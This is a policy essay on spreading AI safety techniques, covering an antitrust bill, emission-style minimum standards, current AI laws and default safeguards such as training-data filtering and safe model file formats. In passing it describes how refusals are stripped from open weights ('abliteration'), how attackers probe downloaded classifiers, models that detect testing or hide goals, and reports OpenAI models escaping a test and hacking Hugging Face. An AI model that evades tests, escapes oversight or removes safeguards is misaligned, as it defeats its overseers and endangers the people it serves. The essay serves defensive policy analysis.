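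The bill would also protect joint delays in developing or releasing AI, but only if the companies first notified the Department of Justice in writing. A company that used either protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively to address a covered risk, though an insubstantial part of the action could serve other purposes. Recipients would need internal controls to limit other uses of what they received. The protection for sharing would not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. The government could still ask a court to stop companies that acted in good faith if their cooperation was likely to increase the covered risks overall.

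These conditions would protect some safety techniques much better than others. A method for keeping AI agents under human control fits the bill's list of six risks well, but a filter for child abuse images doesn't obviously fit any of them. Human feedback might fail the exclusive-purpose test, because it makes products more attractive as well as safer. The bill would also do little to bring in Chinese developers, since it lists China's theft or dangerous use of AI among the risks.

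The bill was introduced on 23 July (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026) and referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee (PolicySoup, *S. 5105 (119th)*, 2026). Its supporters also tried to attach it to defence legislation. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on 17 September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in that legislation earlier in the year. Kitson mentioned the same route but thought Congress was unlikely to pass AI legislation quickly.

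### Would cooperation entrench the largest companies?

Critics suspect that the leading developers want an antitrust exemption to protect their position. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for regulation (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* quotes the administration's term for building barriers against competitors.

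Companies that cooperate on safety could also use it to limit competition. Members of a closed group might share safety methods that newcomers have to discover alone. They might turn their own methods into a standard that suits large companies and is expensive for small ones, perhaps through the standards body that the industry is planning. They could also agree to delay new models just as a smaller rival was about to release a better one. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce discussion noted that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

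Just Security replies that the Senate bill would protect small developers as well as members of the Forum. Small companies arguably need the protection more, because they can't spend as much on lawyers and now have fewer ways to cooperate. The article also cites the burden of proof, the notice to the government and the continued ban on other collusion as safeguards. People who helped to shape the bill wrote the article, so it isn't neutral, but the bill's text supports its description of these safeguards.

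The reply is convincing about what small developers would be allowed to do, but less so about what they would receive, because nothing in the bill requires large companies to include them. A group of leading developers could legally share a technique among themselves and never offer it to anyone else.

There are also ways to reduce the legal uncertainty without an exemption. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed one, and many preferred government guidance, including quick answers to companies that ask about a specific plan. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues that several existing routes allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that state governments can authorise coordination without breaking federal antitrust law.

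Just Security argues that guidance is useful but insufficient, because it doesn't stop private lawsuits. In its cybersecurity example, the agencies said in April 2014 that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about threats. In December 2015, Congress still passed a law to protect such sharing. This precedent shows that Congress can provide legal certainty, but the article gives no figures on how much more companies shared afterwards, so it doesn't show how much cooperation would follow.

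Antitrust guidance may well be enough for a company that only wants to share a safety technique, and publishing the technique may make even guidance unnecessary. The case for an exemption is stronger when companies want to delay their models together, but the risk of entrenching those companies is also greatest then. If Congress grants an exemption, it could address much of this concern by requiring companies that use it to share a technique to offer that technique to any developer willing to use it safely. These companies would still need permission to withhold unfixed weaknesses and dangerous data.

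## How to write a legal duty to use the best available safety technique

Offering to share a technique doesn't help when a developer could use it but chooses not to. The developer in the worked sheet turned down the 2025 classifiers because they would have cost it far more than they brought in. A law could change that decision, but a law that names today's best technique may require an inferior one within a year. Environmental regulators have worked on this problem since the 1970s. They use what lawyers call a best-available-technology standard, measuring how little the cleanest factories pollute and requiring the others to do about as well.

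### Water limits taken from the best plants

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits what factories may discharge into rivers, one industry at a time. According to EPA's *Learn about Effluent Guidelines*, the agency gathers information on the industry's practices, wastewater, treatment methods and finances. It then identifies the best available technology that the industry can afford, and sets a numerical limit based on that technology's performance. State and regional officials write the limit into each factory's permit. A factory can meet the limit without installing the technology the EPA studied.

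The Clean Water Act has several levels of pollution control with different cost tests. At the basic level, the EPA compares the total cost with the reduction in pollution. At the stricter "best available" level, which covers toxic pollutants, it considers cost and asks what is economically achievable. The EPA doesn't consider the effect on a particular river at either level. New plants face the strictest limits because they can be designed to use the best methods from the start.

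The EPA has to review the limits every year. If an industry has no national limit yet, the official who writes the permit sets one case by case, using professional judgement. An AI law would probably need a similar fallback, because new kinds of AI system appear faster than regulators can write rules for them.

### Air standards with a floor

Congress first regulated toxic air pollutants with a standard based on harm, which required the EPA to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". In two decades the agency set standards for only seven substances, according to *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the New Clean Air Act* (Wichers, Cooke and colleagues, 1992). In 1990 Congress listed more than 100 substances and told the agency to start from what the cleanest factories already achieved, with the first standards due in two years and the last in ten. AI regulators could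 benefit from the same change, because they could find out which developer's models fail least often even if they never agree on how likely a catastrophe is.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (2013), described the method in a case about a nearly identical rule for incinerators. The EPA first sets a floor, which is the weakest standard the law permits. The U.S. Code (2014) gives the formula:

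| Who has to comply | Floor |
|---|---|
| Existing plants, in an industry with 30 or more | Average of the best-performing 12% |
| Existing plants, in an industry with fewer than 30 | Average of the best-performing five |
| New plants | Level achieved by the best similar plant |

The EPA does not consider cost when it calculates this floor, as the D.C. Circuit confirmed in *Cement Kiln Recycling Coalition v. Envtl. Protection Agency* (2001). In a second step, the EPA considers whether the industry could do better than the floor, this time taking account of cost, energy use and side effects. It must review each standard at least every eight years.

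The best factories in an industry may still be dangerous, so the EPA must also tighten a standard within eight years of setting it if the remaining pollution leaves too little margin of safety. A lifetime cancer risk of one in a million for the most exposed person is enough to require a further standard.

### Europe's emission ranges

The European Union (EU) gives industry a larger role. For each industrial sector, a bureau in Seville brings together national officials, companies and environmental groups to compare data from real plants and write a reference document on the best available techniques. A technique counts as available only if the sector could use it under economically and technically viable conditions, so the definition includes a cost test. After the member states vote, the European Commission adopts the main conclusions as law.

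Many of these conclusions are emission ranges. For large coal-fired power stations, the 2017 conclusions gave a yearly average of 10 to 75 milligrams of sulphur dioxide per cubic metre of flue gas for new plants and 10 to 130 for existing ones. Existing plants have four years to comply. Local authorities can grant an exception if a plant's location or design would make the costs disproportionate to the benefits. The EU aims to revise each document about every eight years.

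A plant at 130 complied as fully as one at 10, and authorities had little reason to demand a lower figure. A 2024 reform therefore requires them to set the strictest limit each plant can achieve within the range. An AI regulator that published a range of acceptable failure rates should expect most developers to aim for the lenient end, unless it adopted a similar rule.

### What happened to emissions and innovation

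In 2012 the EPA used the floor method to limit mercury from coal-fired power stations. By 2017 American power stations emitted 86% less mercury than in 2010, according to the agency's figures. Coal plants also generated about a third less electricity, but mercury per unit of coal power still fell by nearly 80%. The federal rule probably explains much of the drop, because many plants installed new equipment as the deadline approached, but it doesn't explain all of it, because some states already had their own mercury limits.

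The record on innovation is more mixed. In a 2003 paper on the Clean Air Act, the economist David Popp studied patents for scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from smoke. Before 1990, new coal plants had to install scrubbers under a different part of the Act, which refers to the "best system of emission reduction" and takes cost into account. Inventors responded with scrubbers that cost less to run, but Popp found little evidence that these removed more pollution. Patents did improve removal in the 1990s, when power companies began trading permits to emit sulphur dioxide and each extra tonne they removed was therefore worth money.

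This suggests that a fixed standard encourages research into meeting it more cheaply but gives companies little reason to exceed it. For AI, cheaper compliance would be valuable on its own, since cost often blocks adoption. A law meant to encourage safer techniques as well would have to reward developers for exceeding the standard, or keep raising it.

### A floor for eight developers

Suppose eight frontier developers take the same safety test, and their models fail on 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 3, 5 and 9% of the tasks. The Clean Air Act's rule for small industries averages the best five:

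(0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 1.2) / 5 = 0.6%.

Three developers already meet this floor and five must improve. If those five improve only enough to comply, the average failure rate of all eight falls from 2.5% to 0.5%. More than half of the improvement comes from the developer at 9%. The worst rate, which matters most for misuse, falls from 9% to 0.6%. A newcomer has to match the best developer's rate of 0.2%.

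The floor responds weakly to a breakthrough by one developer.

| Situation | Limit for existing developers | Limit for a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| The rates above | 0.60% | 0.20% |
| The best developer cuts its rate to 0.05% | 0.57% | 0.05% |
| All of the best five cut their rates to 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Everyone meets the 0.60% limit, and the regulator recalculates | 0.44% | 0.20% |

In the second row, the leader's failure rate falls by three quarters, but the limit for its established rivals barely changes because the averaging spreads practices that several developers already share. To spread a single discovery, the regulator has to use the second step and show, with evidence like the worked sheet, that the others could achieve the lower rate at an acceptable cost.

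The rule for new plants could spread a discovery much faster if the law treated each new model as a new plant, because developers replace their models every few months, while factories last for decades. Every developer's next model would have to match the best existing one, and the whole industry would reach 0.2% within about one generation of models. The rule would also be much harsher, because some developers might not know how the leader did it. A regulator could reasonably wait until the method was available to license before applying the rule.

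Even a 0.2% failure rate could be too high, since it would mean 2,000 failures in a million tasks. An AI law would therefore need something like the Clean Air Act's later check on remaining risk, but it would have to come sooner than the Act's eight years.

### What the AI rules require in December 2026

No AI rule yet includes a calculated floor like this. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the best available methods. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists the Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which include evaluating the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The evaluations must use protocols and tools that reflect "the state of the art". That standard applies to testing how dangerous a model is, and the Act leaves more room for argument about how good the developer's safeguards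 must be.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 fills in some of the detail. Companies that sign it commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework, and the code places the state of the art ahead of accepted best practice. A signatory can use a different method if it shows the result is at least as safe. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

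California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a transparency law. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must explain how the developer takes account of recognised standards and industry best practice, but the developer decides what to promise. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In August 2026, after its own models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). California has also adopted standards for independent AI audits, which the governor's office describes as the nation's first (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*).

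New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. An earlier version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version omits the ban. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes an Illinois law that also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has no legal force, though President Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors. In December each of the six signatories agreed to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January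 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

| Rule | Main duty | Who chooses the safeguards | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | State-of-the-art testing, reducing systemic risk, reporting incidents | The developer, subject to review by the AI Office | European Commission |
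| SB 53 | Publishing and following a safety framework, reporting incidents | The developer | California's attorney general |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The developer | New York's attorney general |
| White House Accord | Controls, audits and board oversight | The developer | Nobody |

A developer that read about Anthropic's 2026 classifiers and decided not to use anything like them would break California law only if its own framework had promised such a safeguard. In the EU, the AI Office could argue that the developer had not reduced the risk enough, and a far better method with an overhead of about 1% would be strong evidence. But the AI Office would have to argue this case by case, without a numerical threshold that the developer had clearly missed.

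### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to write common standards themselves. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the work was under way (The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026)). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027.

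李's article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the fullest account of what the body would do. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, decide how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The founders had not decided whether it should also test models itself, as a government centre already does. Meta and many open-weight developers would probably not be included in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them once their models became capable enough.

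The companies are modeling their planned AI standards body on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA's power comes from the government. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to join, and a federal agency approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Joining the AI body would be voluntary, and *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body's enforcement powers remain undefined. Without such powers, it could spread a technique among willing developers but do little about one that refused.

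The companies' leaders had earlier suggested stronger arrangements. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body under federal oversight, whose voluntary reviews could later become a condition for selling a model, while Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block releases from the first day. Either would be closer to environmental law than the present plan. The planned body could still help a future regulator by creating the common tests and records of each developer's performance that any minimum standard would require.

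### Naming a technique or setting a result

A law can require a specific technique or result, or state a general principle such as "models should be safe". Schuett and colleagues compare specific rules with principles. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The researchers recommend starting mostly with principles under close supervision while regulators build expertise, then adding more specific rules over time. Their advice assumes that developers know much more than regulators do and that safety practices are still immature.

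One of their examples of a specific rule requires developers to train models with human feedback. A developer that released GPT-4 after its first round of human feedback, when it still proposed assassinations, would have obeyed the rule. A limit on how often the model helped with violent requests would have caught the problem.

A duty to achieve a result is only useful if someone can measure the result. The EPA can't enforce a numerical water limit without an approved test method. For air pollution, the agency may require particular equipment or working practices if a numerical limit isn't feasible. The same approach would suit AI. The law could require a result for safeguards against misuse, since hostile testers can measure how hard they are to defeat. For abuse images in training data, it would be better to require filtering by name, because the method is mature and a safeguard added later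 is easy to strip out of a downloaded model.

Hidden goals are the hardest case. AuditBench showed that audits still miss many of them, so a limit on the number of misaligned models would mean little. For now, a law could require developers to audit with the best known tools, and leave the numerical limit until those tools improve.

### Keeping the standard up to date

Reviewing the standard every eight years is far too slow for AI. Anthropic's classifiers became far cheaper to run in about a year, so a standard based on the cost of the 2025 design would soon have been much too lenient. A yearly review, with an extra one whenever a developer reports a large improvement, would be more realistic. Between reviews, developers should be free to use any method at least as safe as the required one, which the EU's code already permits.

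The definition of who must comply also goes out of date. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a fixed threshold for "frontier" models covers more companies, including smaller ones, as the technology spreads. Some early thresholds also missed the first reasoning models. Ball therefore prefers to regulate the company rather than the model, which would also cover models that a company uses only internally. This makes sense for duties such as audits, but a failure rate still has to refer to a particular model.

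An automatic review could tighten the standard too much. In the example, recalculating the floor after everyone has complied lowers it from 0.60% to 0.44% without any new discovery, and repeating this would move every developer towards the best developer's rate. American courts have not required the EPA to recalculate its floors at each review. The agency looks for new developments in technology instead, and an AI regulator could do the same.

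### Discoveries that companies would rather hide

If the law requires every company to match the best result, companies may prefer not to produce it. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to clean it better. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement. The eight AI developers could make a similar agreement. If the best four all let their failure rates rise to 1.2%, the floor would double from 0.6% to 1.2%.

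If developers agree among themselves to keep the safety standard low, the obvious remedy is competition law, with leniency for the first to confess. Antitrust exemptions could make such agreements easier to reach, which is another reason to be careful with them.

A developer can also hide a discovery on its own. If it finds a safer but more expensive method, it might fear that the regulator will make it use the method on every product. The Clean Air Act reduces this fear in large industries by leaving some plants that recently reached the lowest emission rates out of the average used to set the standard, generally those that did so in the 18 months before the EPA proposed it. The exception doesn't apply to industries with fewer than 30 plants, so an AI law would have to add its own. A grace period of a few months might be enough, because models change quickly.

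Grace periods only postpone the discoverer's loss, so it would be better to reward it. A universal duty might end the profit the discoverer makes from cautious customers. A government could replace that profit with a prize, or let the discoverer charge rivals a regulated licence fee that is low enough not to become a large part of the alignment tax.

Under the Clean Air Act, the measures behind a standard must not compromise patents or trade secrets. The same rule for AI would let a leading developer set a standard for everyone and refuse to explain how it meets that standard. If a regulator relies on a secret method to tighten a limit, it should require the method's owner to license it.

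### When the test is too weak

A test can be too small to distinguish a developer that meets the limit from one that narrowly exceeds it. On a test of 1,000 tasks, a developer at the 0.6% limit would fail about six and one at 0.8% would fail about eight, a difference that could easily be chance. A regulator would need nearly 15,000 independent tasks to have a 90% chance of catching the second developer while wrongly accusing the first no more than 5% of the time.

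Luck also affects the standard itself. The best developer, with a true failure rate of 0.2%, has a 14% chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure. If that happened, a newcomer would have to match a failure rate of zero, which nobody achieves. The EPA allows for this kind of variation by setting its limits somewhat above the measured average, at a level the best plants would rarely exceed.

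Adding tasks doesn't help if models can detect that they're being tested, so the regulator also needs secret tasks and access to records of real use. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, would require developers to accept outside evaluators. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that evaluators alone can't change a company's behaviour. The law also has to set measurement standards and make companies fix the problems evaluators find.

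### When the industry writes its own rules

Companies have a strong interest in weakening a standard before it applies to them. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied. A minimum standard calculated from measured results is harder to bargain down, because the regulator has no authority to go below it.

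But companies can still lobby over how the regulator groups them. The EPA may divide an industry by class, type and size, and each group then gets its own floor. Suppose the developers at 3, 5 and 9% publish their weights and persuade the regulator to treat open-weight models as a separate category. With only three members, their floor is the average of all three, or 5.7%. Only the developer at 9% has to improve, and the average failure rate of the eight developers falls to 2.0% instead of 0.5%. Some separate categories would be justified, such as one for small models that can't do much harm. But before creating one, the regulator should have to show that the group is less dangerous, not just that its members would find it hard to comply.

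Large companies can also benefit from rules that are too strict. In the example, a newcomer has to reach 0.2% while its established rivals are allowed to stay at 0.6%. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the planned standards body will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-weight developers. Applying the same limit to every developer's new models would remove this advantage.

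Auditors can become too friendly with the companies that pay them. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the White House Accord and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements. Ball proposes that the government authorise and supervise several competing private bodies. Developers that chose to meet one body's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Competition could keep costs down and produce better methods, but it could also draw developers to the most lenient body, a risk Ball includes safeguards against. A common minimum standard that none of the bodies could relax would be a useful addition, particularly because protection from lawsuits gives developers less reason of their own to prevent disasters.

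### Developers outside the law's reach

If the developer with the 9% failure rate is in a country without such a law, the average failure rate falls only to about 1.6%, even if the other seven developers all comply. Anyone looking for the least safe model will still find one with a 9% failure rate.

A government with a large market can apply its law to foreign companies that want to sell there. The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. Sam Altman has proposed an American-led international forum that would go further, certifying countries and companies and using access to advanced models and markets to make them comply.

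The threat of losing a market works best on companies that earn a lot there, and less well on a developer that gives its weights away or has enough customers at home. Regulators can also require local companies that host a foreign model to add the missing safeguards. That would protect most ordinary users of the hosted version, but somebody who downloads the weights could still run the model without the safeguards on their own computers.

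## How to build safety into base models, shared infrastructure and default tools

Most companies that sell AI products don't train a frontier model. They start from someone else's base model, use free software to load it and run it on rented computers. If the model, software or computers already include a safeguard, the company adopts it without having to decide to. A default safeguard, one that applies unless someone removes it, moves the decision to adopt from many companies to a few suppliers.

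### Four suppliers instead of 200 firms

If 200 firms each have an independent 99% chance of installing a safeguard, the chance that all of them install it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13%. If the firms instead get it from four suppliers that are each just as reliable, the chance that all the firms have it is 0.99⁴, or 96%.

| | 200 firms act separately | Four suppliers with 50 firms each | One supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
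| Chance that every firm has the safeguard | 13% | 96% | 99% |
| Average number of firms without it | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that 50 or more firms lack it | Almost zero | 4% | 1% |

The average number of unprotected firms stays the same because each firm still has a 1% chance of going without protection. Relying on suppliers turns many small failures into a few large ones. This helps against misuse, since an attacker will usually find an unprotected firm among 200 that act separately. Relying on suppliers could be worse if the harm grows faster than the number of firms affected, for instance if 50 hospitals lost their systems on the same day. In practice, suppliers may be more reliable than their customers, since one specialist team can serve 50 firms.

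A few suppliers also need less trust in one another than many firms do. Suppose adoption costs 4 and universal adoption is worth 10, as in the strict version of the five-developer game. With 200 firms, each would have to be 99.5% sure that any given other firm would adopt before adopting itself, while with four suppliers, each would have to be only 74% sure of each of the other three.

These gains depend on firms leaving the default alone. If each firm has a one in 1,000 chance of switching it off, the probability that all 200 are protected falls from 96% to 79%. If each firm's chance is one in 100, that probability falls to 13%, the same as when the firms acted separately. A default therefore has to be either hard to remove or convenient enough that almost no firm wants to remove it.

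| Layer | What a supplier can build in | Who controls it | How someone can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ignorance of a dangerous subject | The base model's developer | Retrain the model on the missing material, or supply it in a prompt |
| Model files | A format that can't run hidden code | Model-sharing sites and software libraries | Use the old format, or switch off safe loading |
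| Safety tools | Ready-made classifiers and tests | Whoever maintains the tool | Don't run it, or ignore its results |
| Hosting | Checks on prompts, answers and stored images | The cloud platform | Run the model somewhere else |

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with dangerous biology, about 8% of the main training data. The strictest version removed everything it flagged. In a gentler version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

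The researchers tested the models on biology questions related to weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. They first had to fix the test, because always choosing the longest of four answers scored 46%. On the version that was hardest to guess, the filtered models did no better than chance. They lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge, as anyone with downloaded weights could. They retrained the models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of material that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much retraining as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. They also still lacked the knowledge after retraining on Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid one of the added safeguards. This resistance matters for a default safeguard because companies often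 retrain downloaded models on their own documents and could accidentally remove a safeguard.

An attacker could go further than the researchers did. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The researchers expect good training material to be a bigger obstacle than computing power. The relatively harmless documents and questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and training material on real weapons would probably be harder to assemble.

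Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using facts it finds elsewhere. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of safeguards they tested withstood both retraining and a helpful passage at once. Being able to supply the missing facts later can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because the company could give only vetted biologists access to a database of them.

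Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing harmful behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic text, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be abusive or obey a harmful request without knowing any particular fact, while weapons work depends on precise facts found in few documents. If they are right, filtering can't be the default safeguard against deception or disobedience.

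Filters can be more precise than this one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens and keeping the rest of each document. Rathi and Radford couldn't afford to train models large enough to be dangerous, so as a substitute they tried to filter out medical knowledge while preserving biology. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. Removing whole documents was less effective, and the resulting model matched an unfiltered one trained with about one 30th of the computing.

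Both factors grew with the size of the model, so filtering may work even better for frontier models. But Kimi K3 has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, and the trend would have to continue through that whole increase in size. Rathi and Radford also checked whether a model needs knowledge of a subject to refuse questions about it. Their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one.

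### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot tried something similar on a model close to the frontier. During training, Kimi K3.1 Pro had become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the practice exercises. Moonshot removed both before the open release and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

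To measure the effect, Moonshot tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. It gave the model the program, its source code and a short hint, and allowed three attempts to take control of the program. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results.

| Model | Share of hacking tasks solved |
|---|---|
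| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failure rate on these tasks, from 9.5% to 19%. But that reversed only a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and the model is still a capable hacking tool because it solves about four fifths of the tasks.

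The effect was probably modest partly because of timing. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with further training, so it still had whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training. Filtering that out would have meant training K3 again. Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming far more than weapons biology overlaps with the rest of biology, so a developer that wants a model to be excellent at programming can't remove everything that would help a hacker.

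Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep an open model from advancing what AI can do in hacking, not to make the model harmless. It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. By its own count, the released model also stayed below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, so an attacker who could already download that model gained little, whereas the version without the removal would have been the better tool. This rule is sensible for one developer's next release, but it sets no fixed ceiling, because it lets open models improve as closed ones do.

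### Stripping refusals from a downloaded model

Training a model to refuse is a much weaker default than filtering, at least once the weights are public. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a commentary on terrorist misuse of AI from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, discusses "abliterated" models, which someone has modified to remove their refusals. The attacker usually finds a direction associated with refusing by taking the difference between the model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The attacker then edits the parameters so that the model can no longer produce activity in that direction. In a simplified example with two numbers, if the refusal direction is (1, 0), activity of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

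Removing a model's refusals gives users access to dangerous knowledge the model already has, so it does little to a model that never learned the subject. An open-weight developer should therefore prioritize filtering dangerous material out of the training data and treat refusals as protection against casual misuse.

Companies also inherit the gaps in a base model's safeguards. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards didn't block exploit development or offensive cyber operations. A firm that built a product on K3 lacked that protection unless it added its own.

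### How a safer file format became the default

Changing a default can take years even when the new one is better for nearly everybody. The best-documented case in AI is the file format used to share models. For years most model files used pickle, a standard format in the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer follows to rebuild a saved object. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PickleBall* that these instructions can call almost any function, including one that runs commands on the user's computer. Just loading a malicious model may therefore expose a user's passwords. Security researchers had publicised the danger since 2011.

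In September 2022 Hugging Face released an alternative called safetensors. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes the format as a short header followed by the model's numbers, so the file contains nothing to execute. Models also loaded about 100 times faster on ordinary processors, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, which gave users a selfish reason to switch, as they had with human feedback.

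Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI had the safetensors format checked before they made it the default. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) records a review by two consultants in March 2023. They found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, and the developers fixed several smaller problems. Hugging Face then planned to install safetensors automatically with its popular software library, and to save new models in the format only after enough users could open it.

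Very few model owners had to convert their files themselves, because Hugging Face built a tool that did it. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that this tool accounted for 95.7% of adoptions. But 98.7% of repositories, the online folders that hold models, kept the old files after conversion, so users could still load the unsafe version.

The old format, pickle, declined slowly. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 22,834 model files and found that 59% used unsafe formats. Kellas and colleagues found that in March 2025, two and a half years after the release of safetensors, 44.9% of popular repositories still contained a pickle file and 21% offered nothing else. Users downloaded the pickle-only models more than 400 million times a month. By April 2026, safetensors was the default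 format on Hugging Face's site, and the company had handed control of the format to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. The maintainers were working to bring it into PyTorch, the free software that many developers use to build models.

PyTorch had meanwhile added a safer way to load the old files. It allows only functions from an approved list, and it became the default about two years after its introduction. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files had a model that the safer method couldn't load. Some software libraries responded by turning the protection off for everyone who used them, so a user could lose the safeguard without choosing to.

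The researchers' own tool, PickleBall, addresses the cause of these failures. It reads a library's code to work out which functions a legitimate model needs, and permits only those. In their test it rejected all 84 malicious models but loaded only 79.8% of the harmless ones, so some libraries would probably switch it off too. Inconvenience matters even when a default safeguard is free, because the people it inconveniences are the ones who remove it.

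### Shared classifiers and shared tests

A classifier that reads text can work with any model, unlike the probes in Anthropic's 2026 design. Meta released such a classifier, Llama Guard, in December 2023. OpenAI followed in 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, which checks text against a policy the user writes. A small company can download either one and avoid much of the work of building its own.

A published classifier isn't yet a default, because each company still has to install it, choose how strict it should be and pay to run it. A supplier could make it a default by including it in the standard software that runs the model. Attackers can also download the classifier and test thousands of phrasings in private until one gets through, so each company has a reason to add examples or checks that it keeps secret.

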